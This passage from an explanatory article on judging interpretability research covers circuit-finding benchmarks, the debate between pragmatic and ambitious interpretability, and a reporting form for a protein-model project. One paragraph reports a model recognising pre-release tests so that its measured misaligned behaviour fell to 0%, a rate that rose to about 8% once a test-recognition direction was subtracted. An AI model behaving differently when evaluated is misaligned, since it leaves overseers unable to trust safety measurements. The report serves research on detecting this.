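| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over several steps between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Gradient estimate, with average activations as replacements | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Comparing the outputs and inputs of connected parts, without intervening | 0.42 | 0.71 |

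Replacing each connection in turn came closest to GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have done worse because it used fewer examples, and that testing connections separately can miss how they work together. The table covers only one known circuit, so it can't show which methods are best in general, but it does show that a method can reproduce one network's behaviour well and still fail to find the mechanism in another.

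On the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a mapping to find directions that behave like the chosen variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For the variable in Gemma 2 that stores the position of the right choice in the multiple-choice task, average accuracy across layers was 77% for alignment search, 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected autoencoder features. These results are a reason for caution about building an explanation of a protein model from a feature catalogue.

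*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark later in 2025, in which three teams worked on circuits and one on variables. On the circuit track, it helped to combine several methods and to discard connections whose effect changed sign between samples, but the best method depended on the metric. On the variable track, nonlinear mappings raised average accuracy on the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama. Arad and colleagues caution that the gain may come from the mapping itself.

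CPR can be misleading, as a comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) shows. The paper tests a new method, JuntaLearner, against an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. But the sum of 1 − CMD across the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12.

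Even a method that performs best on every benchmark task might fail on a protein or genome model. Those tasks have short answers and carefully paired inputs, whereas ESMFold produces a whole structure from activations for every pair of amino acids. The variable track leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, but a full explanation of a scientific model has to cover its mistakes. Arora and colleagues also note that the circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, large components that may each do several things.

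A team could narrow this gap by testing its methods on a small network whose workings it already knows before using them on ESMFold. It could invent sequences in which a simple rule determines where hairpins occur, then train the network to apply that rule in known parts of the network. If the methods miss a backup mechanism that the team planted there, nobody should trust them to find the ones in ESMFold.

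### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

Since late 2025, researchers have argued about whether full explanation is the right goal. Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 work on modular addition, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

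Their experience with sparse autoencoders is the strongest part of their case. They spent much of 2024 on them, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. The error fell but stayed above zero, and nobody could say what the improvement meant for understanding. They learned more from testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better. The prediction turned out to be largely false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

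They also give an example of success without full understanding. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers improved the test, without explaining the network, by subtracting a direction associated with this recognition. The rate rose to about 8%.

Nanda and colleagues warn that a team using a proxy task can optimise for the task's quirks and lose sight of the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that if every method has to beat simpler ones that ignore the network's internals, researchers will keep the methods that do so, whether or not they produce understanding. However, a proxy task can also test understanding directly, which Nanda and colleagues explicitly allow. For example, a team could derive a surprising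 prediction from its explanation and check it.

Gao defends the ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. The field has no watertight definition of full understanding, but Gao argues that it can measure progress by passing increasingly strict tests. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. Gao's team has trained unusually sparse language models in which about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain a simple behaviour. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing names used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The sparse circuits also passed a harder test, which set the parts outside them to their average values over all the training data rather than over the task data alone. But Gao's team built these models to be easy to interpret, so the improvement is weaker evidence of progress on ordinary networks.

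A reader replying to Gao's post argues that no person could keep all the details of a large network in mind, and that self-repair makes even approximate guarantees difficult in practice. ARC is also ambitious but would start with much smaller networks. It thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In its view, explaining networks with a few hundred weights should become fairly easy before anyone expects to explain one with billions.

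The pragmatic test is better for deciding whether a method is worth the effort, but it can't establish that an explanation is complete, because an incomplete one can be just as useful. ARC's test can establish completeness for a small network, but success there doesn't guarantee success on ESMFold. A funder who wants a full explanation of ESMFold should ask for both correct predictions about new interventions on ESMFold itself and a complete account of a small network, to show that the methods can produce one.

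### Promises with dates

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, was asked in Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* when people would confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network. He replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and added that this might require a new idea of what the basic units of computation are.

Ho measures progress as the percentage of a network that researchers can explain by reconstructing it from extracted concepts. Nanda and colleagues found essentially the same measure hard to interpret. The percentage could reach 99% by 2028 without anyone knowing how the concepts interact.

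There is much further to go by ARC's measure, which is the size of the largest network it believes it more or less fully understands. In January 2026, that network had 32 weights. The number would have to double about 30 times, or once every five weeks, to reach the 40 billion weights of the larger Evo 2 by the end of 2028. Progress may be less gradual than that, since an automatic method that worked on one trained network might soon work on much larger ones. But no such method exists yet, even for trained networks of a few hundred weights.

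The promise also omits the network, the behaviour and how accurate the explanation has to be. A version that others could check might be: "By 31 December 2028, we will publish an account of how the 7-billion-weight Evo 2 recognises the boundaries of genes. After publication, an independent group will choose 1,000 interventions, half of which change the output, and the account will correctly predict the results of at least 90% of them."

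### A one-page reporting form

Researchers can report a project's progress in the same specific terms. The form below uses the illustrative results for the hairpin circuit, with some further invented details.

| Entry | What to report | Hairpin project |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour, the contrast and the permitted error, with the date when the team fixed them | Why ESMFold's middle blocks produce a hairpin and not a helix; 95% agreement, and 90% after matching interventions; fixed before testing |
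| Inputs | What the account covers, and which inputs the team kept for testing | Natural proteins of under 200 amino acids and their mutated versions; 500 natural proteins and their mutated versions kept for testing |
| Level | The units of the account, and which of the six levels it has reached | Features and the operations that connect them; levels 1 to 4 |
| Tests passed | Every test run, including failures, with baselines and replacement values | 95% agreement with average values from helices, 83% with values from random proteins; random circuits 55%; 70% of new interventions predicted, against 50% for always answering "no change" |
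| Remainder | Errors, parts without a role and signs of missing backups | 25 natural test proteins wrong, 18 of them with the same type of turn; agreement falls to 61% after the worst removal found |
| Rival accounts | Other explanations that fit, and the experiment that would separate them | Another team claims that the network needs the turn signal throughout; removal after alignment not yet tried |
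| Evidence outside the model | Experiments on nature, and whether the team wrote down its prediction first | Salt experiment planned and prediction written; no results yet |

The team should fill in a new form every year and keep the old ones. If next year's form has the same target and the explanation is now correct for the 18 proteins with the unusual turn, the team has probably found a missing part of the mechanism. If agreement has risen because those proteins were removed from the inputs, a reviewer can see that by comparing the forms.
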